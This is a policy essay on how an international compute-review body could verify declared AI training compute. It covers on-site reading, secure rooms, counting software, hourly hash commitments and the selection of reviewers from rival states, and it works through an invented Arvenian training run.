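The climate code's ban on copying would do little to protect the training methods that a log reveals. An expert who could not memorise several million lines could still easily remember that the developer doubled the share of computer code in the training data for the last tenth of the run. A leak would also be hard to prove, because a competitor that adopted the same method could say that its own researchers had discovered it. A government that wanted its own AI companies to catch up would have a strong reason to ask an expert it had nominated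 what the log contained.

Reviewers also need to search a log with software, so they must keep it on a computer, which attackers may try to break into. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models for several companies, reported in a security update that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March 2026 and ran up charges (METR, 2026). In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that staff had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses. A body that held the logs of every leading developer would attract more capable attackers.

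### Supervised reading at the developer's site

The least novel arrangement is for reviewers to read the log at the developer's office. The developer opens the relevant records on its own computers, and the reviewers search those records while an employee watches. The reviewers also question the engineers, write their findings on site and let the developer check the text for secrets before they leave. The developer can hide what the reviewers don't need, as in managed access under arms-control treaties.

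Some AI companies already voluntarily admit outside reviewers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. It explained that it could not publish everything that mattered to its safety work, and gave compute and training details as examples of commercially sensitive information.

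METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that this kind of access can change reviewers' conclusions. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

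A longer review that ended the same month came closer to what a compute-review body would do. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including on training compute. METR became confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's recent acceleration. But it did not complete a planned check of how the company divided its compute between safety and other research, because Anthropic dropped it midway.

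Anthropic also decided what the public could read. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. A compute-review body could adopt the same disclosure rule, so that other governments would know which conclusions depended on evidence they could not see.

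The same access led to a dispute about whether a threshold had been crossed. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Compute reviewers who had seen the whole Arvenian log might also be able to conclude only that a breach was plausible, and the treaty would need a rule for that case.

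Reviewers can also accept a company's conclusion but fault the evidence for it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and agreed that a particular risk was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". A compute-review body could similarly find that a run was below the threshold but the developer had documented it badly.

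Reviewers who read the logs on site could later disclose what they remember. Close contact with the developer can also compromise the reviewers' independence. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict checked the person's work.

A developer could get a false log past reviewers because it controls the computers. It could prepare a second set of records, or leave out the jobs from the last 30 days. Reviewers can make this harder by choosing records at random, comparing them with electricity bills and interviewing engineers separately. A developer with a few loyal, well-prepared employees might still succeed.

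Of the four forms of access, only this one is known to have been used at leading AI companies. But METR's reviews are voluntary, and METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Nobody has tried the arrangement with reviewers from a rival state.

### A secure room run by the body

The compute-review body could instead keep a copy of the agreed records in its own guarded room. The developer would supply them on an encrypted drive, and the body's staff would load them onto computers with no network connection. Reviewers would leave their phones outside and do all their work in the room. A second official would check each page of findings for secrets before it left the room.

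If the review body held a copy of the logs, reviewers would have more freedom than at the developer's office, because the developer could not watch what they searched for or end the review when their questions became awkward. The body could also keep the copy and compare it with the developer's next declaration.

The developer would take a larger risk in return, because someone who broke into this room could take the entire file, whereas a dishonest reviewer at the developer's site might remember only a few facts. The body could limit the damage by accepting only the records needed for a count. For the dispute over the length of the Arvenian run, it would ask for job records, checkpoint dates and electricity data, and leave the training data and the weights with the developer. For the dispute over utilisation, it would also need the operations per step, which are more sensitive.

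The main weakness is that a company could give reviewers a false copy of its logs. Reviewers could examine the copy thoroughly and still not know whether it matches the records at the data centre. Britain had a similar problem with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Security-cleared reviewers in Banbury studied Huawei's source code, but for years they could not confirm that it was exactly the code running in British networks. A compute-review body would need to visit the data centre and copy some records itself.

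The equipment for such a room is ordinary, and a determined body could probably set one up within a year. Persuading developers to send their logs there would be harder, especially if the staff included citizens of a rival state.

### Software that releases only an answer

No person has to read the log if a computer program can do the count. The procedure might go like this:

1. The developer and the body agree on a program that checks the log for contradictions and adds up the operations.
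2. Experts from both sides inspect its code.
3. The developer loads the full log onto a computer that both sides have examined and sealed.
4. The program gives one of three answers: below the threshold, above it, or inconsistent.
5. Both sides watch the computer erase the log.

Chemical weapons inspectors similarly use instruments that report only listed chemicals. A compute threshold suits the method well because the treaty specifies the one number that matters.

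A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but the body could learn a lot by changing the threshold and running the program again. Ten answers would narrow a total somewhere below 10²⁶ to a range of about 10²³. The treaty should therefore fix the question in advance and limit how often the body may ask it. The two sides would also have to make sure that nobody had hidden extra instructions in the program.

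The software can check only the log it receives. It could detect step times that don't fit the declared number of chips, or checkpoints that are too far apart. But the developer would know these tests, since it helped choose them, and could write a program to generate a false log that passes them.

Records that the chips themselves produce would be harder to fake. Baker and colleagues describe security features that could make chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis. Some versions of these features are already common because they also protect against hackers. However, both governments would have to trust the chips, and one may suspect the manufacturer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found no single test gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary who tampers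 with a chip's design or production.

A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a developer prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data, could remove the need for a shared computer. Proving that the entries in a log add up to less than 10²⁶ should take little computation, because the calculation is only a long sum. It would take far more to prove that the chips carried out the training the log describes.

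Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular model produced a particular reply, and suggests that such proofs could help to verify agreements on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Producing the proof takes roughly 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

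FlashProve covers the use of a finished model, not its training, which involves different calculations. If training had the same 72-fold overhead, proving the whole Arvenian run would take up 1.44 million chips for 120 days. No developer would agree to that, but one might agree to prove a small random sample of the run.

The counting program would be easy to write today, but two rival governments do not yet have a computer that both trust to run it. Baker and colleagues include small clusters that both sides can physically secure in their list of things that still have to be built.

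### Commitments made during training

All three arrangements so far begin after the run, when the developer has had months to alter its records. Cryptographic commitments would prevent later changes. They rely on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone with the file can calculate the same code, but nobody can work back from the code to the file or find a different file that produces it. The process has four steps:

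1. Every hour, the developer calculates a hash of the latest part of its log and of the current checkpoint.
2. It sends the hashes to the body, which records when they arrived.
3. After the run, the body picks some of the hours at random.
4. The developer takes the records for those hours to a secured facility, where a computer checks that they match the hashes. It then repeats that part of the training from one checkpoint and compares the result with the next.

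The body would never need to see the records. Repeating the training could also settle the dispute over utilisation, because the facility's computer could count the operations in each sampled hour without revealing the model's structure.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early version of this idea. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the developer would keep enough information to prove to inspectors which training run had produced the snapshot. Governments would also track chip sales so nobody could assemble a large secret cluster.

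Cankaya and colleagues propose making the commitments at the network cables instead of on the chips. Their device would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world and hash everything that enters or leaves. Optical splitters would give the developer and the inspectors separate copies of the signal carrying the hashes, so the developer could check that the inspectors received nothing else. The device would also rewrite parts of the traffic in which the developer might hide a message. The researchers expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

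Random checks can be very effective. If a share p of the records is false and the body checks k of them, it finds at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 checks would give a 96 per cent chance of finding a false one. If the Arvenian developer trained for 150 days but labelled 30 of them as customer service, a fifth of its records would be false, and 14 checks would give the same chance. Those checks would mean repeating 14 hours of work by 20,000 chips, which would take a cluster of 1,000 similar chips about 12 days.

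This works only if the developer has committed to records for every chip and every hour, because a random sample can't include a day that the developer left out. The device on the cables would catch some omissions, but a cluster can train for weeks without sending much to the outside. Cankaya and colleagues' device makes it harder to get the results of secret work out of a data centre, but they acknowledge that it does not directly stop the work.

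Outsiders can learn little from the hashes beyond when the run started and ended, provided the developer adds a secret random number to each short record before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider who suspected that a record read "20,000 chips" could hash those words and see whether the hashes matched.

A developer could still commit to a false log from the first day. Repeating parts of the training should expose an ordinary fabrication, but Baker and colleagues list code and data designed to fool such partial checks as an unsolved problem. Rounding also varies between computers, so an honest repetition may not match exactly, and a dishonest developer could try to hide changes within the margin reviewers allow for this. Commitments at one data centre also don't reveal an undeclared run at another.

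Hashing is an old technique that takes little compute, so developers could start using it to commit to their logs now, before any treaty exists. The other parts of verification need more work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most of the hardware methods best suited to a treaty need further research or are speculative, while the methods already available are of limited use for one.

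### Using the methods together

Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. That seems achievable for checking something as narrow as a compute total, but probably not with a single tool. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to verify several possible agreements. It uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, according to IAPS, a research institute whose staff contributed to it.

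Baker and colleagues favour using several methods that can each detect a violation independently. They describe six. Three are technical: features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. They expect determined states to get around the technical methods until research has advanced considerably. The methods that rely on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work when employees are loyal or afraid.

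For the Arvenian declaration, the body could begin with the evidence that exposes the least confidential information. Two reviewers could count the chips and compare the job records with the electricity bills. Within days, this might settle how long the run lasted. If utilisation were still in dispute, the agreed software could calculate it from the full log. The body could reserve supervised reading and repeated training for cases where the log looked inconsistent or a whistleblower made a credible report.

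The result would still have a margin of error. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if a company tried to cheat, but they consider their own basic method too weak for that. Their estimate concerns how a company divides its compute among activities, so it may not apply to a single run. If it did, the true Arvenian total would be at most 8.8 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. But a run declared at 9.5 × 10²⁵ could have used slightly more than 10²⁶ without reviewers being able to detect it.

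A treaty could at least ensure that good records exist for such cases by requiring hourly commitments for any run that a developer expects to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The Arvenian run would have passed that level after about two weeks.

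## How a compute-review body could choose reviewers that rival states accept

Most people who could judge a disputed training log work, or recently worked, for the companies that would have to submit one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. The estimate is based on the 2,708 contributors listed for six well-known models, about 80 per cent of whom worked on the three American models and the rest on the three Chinese ones. Far fewer people can run the largest projects. The head of an Amazon research lab said he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a leading model with a very large amount of compute.

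A review team needs only one or two people who have managed large training runs, and only for disputes over utilisation. Data-centre engineers in many countries could count chips or compare job records with electricity bills.

Nationality is a harder problem. A rival state will probably believe its own expert's report that a run stayed below the threshold, but the developer has most to fear from that expert. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors who enter a data centre only to certify the amount of compute could also learn about its hardware, weaknesses and security systems.

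### Nomination or open recruitment

Rival states have usually sent their own people to inspect each other. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues studied a database at Uppsala University that covers 99 verification arrangements in arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found that the two states inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral arrangements. In treaties with more members, an international body inspected in 18 of 38 arrangements. International bodies also handled nine of the 13 arrangements for checking a suspected violation. These figures count what treaties provided for, so they don't show which kind of inspector found more violations.

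Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral agreements under which governments oversee AI labs, and preparing an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, instead recommend a purpose-built inspectorate, partly because states would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

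If governments nominate reviewers, each government gets people it has vetted and is inclined to believe. But it may choose them for loyalty and, as in climate review, can keep out a competent critic. Open recruitment would bring in academics, retired engineers and former company staff whom no government would think to nominate. But an intelligence service could tell one of its people to apply, and a government might forbid its citizens to join without permission.

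The body could combine open applications with government nominations by letting anyone apply, testing all applicants, and asking governments to nominate people for the politically sensitive seats only from those who passed. Keeping governments out of individual cases would also help. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggests a council of 40 member states and a separate committee of 15 to 20 technical experts. A similar council could approve the compute-review body's list of reviewers once a year, and staff could then assign people from it.

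### Borrowed experts or salaried staff

Pay is an obstacle to hiring a permanent staff. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on leading AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also say the OPCW loses experienced people because it limits inspectors to seven years' service. A compute-review body that copied both the pay and the time limit would probably lose the people it trained to the companies it reviews.

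Borrowed experts cost less and know current methods. Current knowledge matters because AI capabilities change on cycles of six to 24 months, by the same paper's estimate, and a reviewer who left industry four years ago may not recognise a new way of training. But borrowed experts return to their employers, which may compete with the company they have just reviewed. Climate reviewers also often decline invitations or leave before the report is finished, and their employers have far less to lose from their absence than an AI company would.

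Everyone who reads logs should probably be salaried staff, with outside specialists used for narrow questions. The body would have to pay much more than the UN does. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point to the American board that oversees financial auditors as a model, a private nonprofit with government backing. Organisations of this kind can pay more than a government department.

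### Written examinations and invented logs

A written examination can show whether candidates know which operations the treaty counts. It is cheap, and two governments can easily agree on how to mark it. But like the climate examinations, it would not show whether candidates can pick out the relevant facts themselves, because whoever writes the questions has already done that.

The body could also give candidates an invented log and a week to study it. In one log, 30 days of training might be recorded as customer service. A good candidate would notice that the electricity bill is too high for the recorded work, ask for the missing records and write a finding that reveals nothing about the model. A second log could look odd but be honest, to screen out candidates who see cheating everywhere.

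The body can also use invented logs to test whether nationality affects judgement. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring the quality of audits by whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If 20 candidates from each bloc read the same log separately and their verdicts divide by nationality, the body has evidence of an effect that a written examination could not reveal.

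Realistic logs would be expensive to produce, and the body would need new ones every year because a developer that obtained the answers would learn which kinds of cheating reviewers look for. The body could save money by first using the written examination to reduce the number of candidates.

### Former employers and shares

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors in either direction. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit and have everyone else on the team disclose their shares. They suggest that recent employees with rare skills work on a narrow technical task under someone else's direction.

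After a two-year cooling-off period, a former employee's knowledge of a company's methods has lost much of its commercial value, but they are also much less able to recognise those methods in a log. A one-year period might be reasonable for a specialist who answers one question, and three years for the person who signs the report. Reviewers may also need time to sell their shares, since former employees of a private company often can't sell at short notice.

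Financial disclosure will miss some of the reviewer ties that matter most to rival states. A reviewer may own no shares and still have a brother in military intelligence or a government promise of a university post. The disclosure form should ask about government work, research grants and family ties to security services. Someone also has to check the answers, which neither climate confidentiality code requires. Outsiders may be unable to check much of what reviewers from a closed society report.

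### A limited right to refuse

No state would join without some right to refuse reviewers, but Iran's use of that right against the IAEA shows the danger of leaving it unlimited. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further, requiring both the inspected state and the state that requested a challenge inspection to approve the inspectors. The inspection also needs the agreement of a council that includes the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

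The body could instead let each state refuse a fixed share of the list, but the share would have to apply to each specialty. Suppose a rival bloc has 12 people on the list, and only four of them can judge utilisation. A state with three refusals could refuse three of those four, leaving one person to do the work. If the state could refuse only a quarter of each specialty, three of the four would remain.

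Objections based on evidence, such as an undisclosed job with a competitor, should not count towards the limit on refusals. The body's ethics staff would decide them. States that refuse a reviewer without giving a reason would have to do so before the body announces a team, as they do for chemical weapons inspectors.

National law could prevent even an agreed reviewer from doing the work. Scher and colleagues point out that American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export that needs a licence. A company that accepted a Chinese reviewer might therefore break the law by opening the log to them. Security clearances would cause a similar problem, because a state that alone decides who gets one could reject reviewers without limit. The treaty would need to exempt approved reviewers from such rules, and national parliaments would have to pass the exemption.

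### Paired leads, a neutral chair and published dissent

Climate review pairs lead reviewers from developed and developing countries, while the draft by Scher and colleagues pairs inspectors from rival states. An American and a Chinese inspector at the training site must both approve a run above 10²² FLOP before it starts.

Requiring both leads to agree works for permission to start a training run, because a run that has not started can wait, but it works badly for a finding about a run that is already over. The rival's lead could keep an honest developer under suspicion indefinitely if both had to agree that it complied, and the developer's allies could protect it every time if both had to agree that it cheated.

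A neutral chair could prevent deadlock but would be hard to find, because few countries have people with the right experience and depend on neither American nor Chinese technology. Either side would also find a chair acting alone less convincing than one of its own experts. The best arrangement is probably two lead reviewers, one from each rival bloc, and a chair they choose together, much as the two sides' arbitrators often choose a third in a commercial dispute.

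Requiring consensus would encourage the team to keep looking for evidence that everyone accepts, but it would also reward the most stubborn member and keep outside readers from learning what the team disagreed about. Publishing dissents would be more honest, but a reviewer under orders from home could dissent in every case. The body could therefore let members dissent only if they identify the records that support their view, and have a second team check those records. Readers should give much more weight to a reviewer who sides against their own bloc than to a split along national lines.

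Each reviewer should sign the conclusion they support. Brundage and colleagues cite research finding that requiring lead financial auditors to sign their findings improved the results.

### Penalties and immunity

A reviewer needs some protection from the courts of the country under review, but complete immunity would also protect someone who stole confidential information. The chemical weapons rules are a reasonable model because an inspector can lose immunity over a proven leak.

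Even then, punishment would depend on the reviewer's own government. Neither a Chinese nor an American court is likely to jail a reviewer for bringing home the other country's secrets. Criminal penalties would mainly deter reviewers who come from neutral countries or who live or travel abroad.

The treaty could also penalise the government, for example by taking away one of its seats on the list for two years. Governments would then have a reason to nominate careful people and not interfere with their work. But a state could invent a leak to get rid of a rival's reviewers. An independent panel would therefore have to confirm the leak before any penalty applied, and most leaks are hard to prove.

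### Staffing the Arvenian review

The Arvenian declaration of 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP shows how these choices work in combination. The developer says it used 20,000 chips for 120 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Suppose the rival government that suspects 150 days or 50 per cent is Kestria's, another invented country. The body sends four reviewers, including one Kestrian but no Arvenians.

| Seat | Reviewer | What this person reads |
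|---|---|---|
| Chair | Brazilian statistician on the body's staff | Chip count, job records, checkpoint dates, electricity bills and the counting program's answer |
| Lead reviewer, Kestria's bloc | Kestrian data-centre engineer | The same |
| Lead reviewer, Arvenia's bloc | Electrical engineer from a country allied with Arvenia | The same |
| Training specialist | Swiss researcher who left an AI company three years ago and sold her shares | Step times, number format and operations per step, but only if the program reports an inconsistency |

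The three generalists visit the data centre. They find 20,000 chips, and the electricity bill matches 120 days. The agreed program then reports that the run was below the threshold, so the Swiss specialist has nothing to open. The public report could say:

> The team found that the declared training run used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Three reviewers checked the number of chips and the length of the run, and an agreed program calculated the speed from records that no reviewer read.

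Kestria already had the declared figures, so it mainly learns that they are roughly true. From the total, it can work out that the model's parameters multiplied by its training tokens come to about 1.4 × 10²⁵. It can't tell whether that means 200 billion parameters and 69 trillion tokens, or 800 billion and 17 trillion. Its engineer may also remember the exact start date, the layout of the hall and the make of the cooling equipment.

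The treaty could protect somewhat more information by withholding the declared total and utilisation from other governments and publishing only that the run was below 10²⁶. The Kestrian engineer would still know the number of chips and days, but could infer only that utilisation was below about 48 per cent.

Scher and colleagues would give rivals far more information. Their technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If Arvenia and Kestria held those two positions, both would see everything the body collected, so dividing the records among reviewers would not keep either state's records from the other.

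### The same review with a refusal, a leak and a split

Suppose Arvenia objects to the Kestrian engineer after the body has announced the team. Arvenia used both of its refusals in January, so its objection can succeed only if it has evidence. If it shows that she failed to disclose two years with the Kestrian army, the ethics staff remove her. Kestria's bloc has eight hardware reviewers on the list, and another Kestrian takes her place a week later. The delay does little harm if the developer has already sent hourly hashes of its log.

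If the objection fails and Arvenia still keeps her out, the other reviewers can finish the review, but the report should say that Arvenia excluded someone it had agreed to accept. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, and the body could do the same here. If Arvenia had had an unlimited right of refusal, it could have removed all eight people without breaking a rule, and Kestria would probably have ignored the report.

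In the second case, a Kestrian newspaper reports a month after the review that the model has 400 billion parameters. Arvenia blames the engineer. The access records clear her because they show that nobody on the team opened the files containing the model's structure. The leak probably came from the developer's own staff or from hackers.

She would be in a worse position if the newspaper had printed the start date of the run, which three reviewers and many of the developer's employees had read. The body could suspend the three reviewers from new reviews while it investigated, but it would probably never find out who talked. The finding on the declaration would still stand, since a leak doesn't change the number of chips or the electricity bill. For this kind of information, limiting what reviewers read protects the developer better than any penalty.

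The team could also split over the electricity bill. Suppose the bill matches 134 days of chip use, 14 more than the developer reported for training, and the developer says the chips served customers on the extra days. The Kestrian reviewer doesn't believe this, but the engineer from Arvenia's bloc does. Even if the chips were training for all 134 days, the total at 40 per cent utilisation would be about 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still under the threshold. The chair should get both reviewers to sign a finding of compliance and record their disagreement about the total.

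A bill that matches 150 days is a different matter, because the total would then be 1.04 × 10²⁶ if the developer had trained throughout. Before anyone publishes a dissent, the body could repeat randomly chosen hours of the disputed month's work, using the hashed records. If the developer can't produce those records and the leads still disagree, the report might read:

> The team agrees that the run used between 8.3 × 10²⁵ and 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP but disagrees on whether the chips were training during 30 disputed days. The chair and one lead reviewer could not confirm compliance, and the other lead reviewer's reasons appear in an annex.

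This result is unsatisfying, but governments could act on it by requiring the developer to keep better records or by treating missing records as violations in themselves. A consensus rule would probably have produced a vaguer sentence or no report.

### How many people the body would need

The number of staff the body needs depends mainly on how many declarations lead to a visit. Suppose it receives 60 declarations a year for runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which developers might have to start sending hashes. Suppose also that it checks 45 of them using only records and the counting program, visits 12 sites, and has three serious disputes. METR's longer review at Anthropic took roughly 28 person-weeks, which is a fair guide to the work a dispute would take.

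| Kind of review | Number a year | Person-weeks each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records and program only | 45 | 3 | 135 |
| Site visit by four people for three weeks | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| Serious dispute | 3 | 28 | 84 |
| All | 60 | – | 363 |

If each reviewer spends 30 weeks a year on reviews and the rest on training, leave and new methods, the body would need about 12 full-time reviewers. In practice it would need more, perhaps 25, because every team must have the right specialties and nationalities, and some reviewers will have conflicts of interest. Security, computing, legal and administrative staff might bring the total to 50. By comparison, the OPCW has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

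Paying 25 reviewers $500,000 each would cost $12.5 million a year. The Arvenian run alone took 57.6 million chip-hours, which would cost $115 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Competitive salaries are therefore affordable, though staff at other UN bodies might resent them.

The scarce training specialists would have perhaps 65 person-weeks of work, enough for two or three people. The list might need 15 of them to allow for refusals and conflicts. That is a small share of the 5,000 people Scher and colleagues count, so the difficulty would be finding 15 who are willing to leave industry and whom both sides can accept.

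Permanent inspection would take many more people. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes physical inspection as usable now but labour-intensive, and notes that visits cannot provide continuous monitoring. Scher and colleagues mention that the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. Doing the same at 40 large data centres would take 80 people. If two rival states each wanted someone present day and night at each centre, they would need about 400 people, since filling one post around the clock takes roughly five.

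International inspectorates have dealt with this problem partly by using cameras, seals and sensors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that these inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly. The researchers propose making it the main form of AI monitoring and sending inspectors when the data look wrong. If the data triggered inspections automatically, no government would have to accuse another, which governments seldom do when the suspect has a powerful ally.

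### What governments and companies have agreed so far

No government has proposed such a body in the talks of late 2026, but some elements of one are under discussion. The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that the two presidents also agreed on a channel for AI safety. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

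A guardrail could be anything from a telephone line to a limit on training, and only a limit would need reviewers. The two governments also seem to want different things, a contrast that Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. BigGo Finance reports that Washington had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. A country that restricts chip sales to its rival is unlikely to let the rival's engineers study how its own companies use those chips.

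Britain's plan is closer to review because it would let independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks. Andy Burnham proposed this as one of four guardrails in a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, described in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement does not say who would choose the experts or whether they could be foreign. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

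The institute could supply good training specialists, but China would probably count them as members of the American bloc. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Britain might do more for a compute-review body by getting the two countries to agree on selection rules than by offering its own reviewers.

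In the United States, outside checks on AI companies may start within weeks. Six companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The deadline is part of a September accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. A report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls it nonbinding.

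These auditors will gain the experience that a compute-review body would need, but that work may also disqualify them, since an auditor who takes OpenAI's money in 2027 could hardly judge its declaration in 2028. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries, and they wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors. The Chinese government would have even less reason to trust an auditor chosen by an American company.

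### Whether a rival would ever admit them

History supports doubts that rival states would accept outside reviewers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War. When the superpowers reached agreements in the early 1970s, they verified them with satellites and other intelligence instead. An article in Lawfare argues that proposals for an international AI agency must account for the trouble inspectorates have had with Iran, Syria and Russia.

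But under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union eventually let 30 American inspectors live beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and watch every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The American stay lasted 13 years, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles but could not enter the factory, according to Scher and colleagues.

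The Votkinsk inspections are a good precedent for letting a rival's engineer count chips and read electricity bills, but a poor one for letting her read a training log, which reveals far more than a truck's weight. The Kestrian reviewer in the Arvenian case therefore sees only hardware and job records. Even that may be too much for the United States or China to accept at present, and neutral reviewers would be easier to accept, at least for a first agreement.

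In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage makes a different objection, that such an agency would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. Reviewers of declarations can't find a data centre that nobody has declared. Baker and colleagues would leave much of the search for undeclared data centres to national intelligence services, which have often alerted the IAEA to violations. They argue that giving an international agency its own spies would expose states to new risks. A small country without an intelligence service of this kind might still trust the United States to watch China, because the United States has its own reasons to do so.

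Countries outside the two blocs also object to how treaties divide burdens and authority. *Who watches the watchers* examines 128 arms-control agreements and finds that those with stronger monitoring powers also impose heavier compliance burdens, but the power to contest findings does not keep pace. It raises the concern that poorer countries would bear the burden of an AI treaty without sharing the authority. Neutral chairs would give some of them a real part in reviews, if the body also paid to train their candidates.

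The United States and China could try out reviewers before they agree on any limit. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* suggests that developing verification methods together could build trust in the results. The two governments could start with an invented log, because it contains nobody's secrets. Each could send ten engineers to examine it separately and then compare findings.
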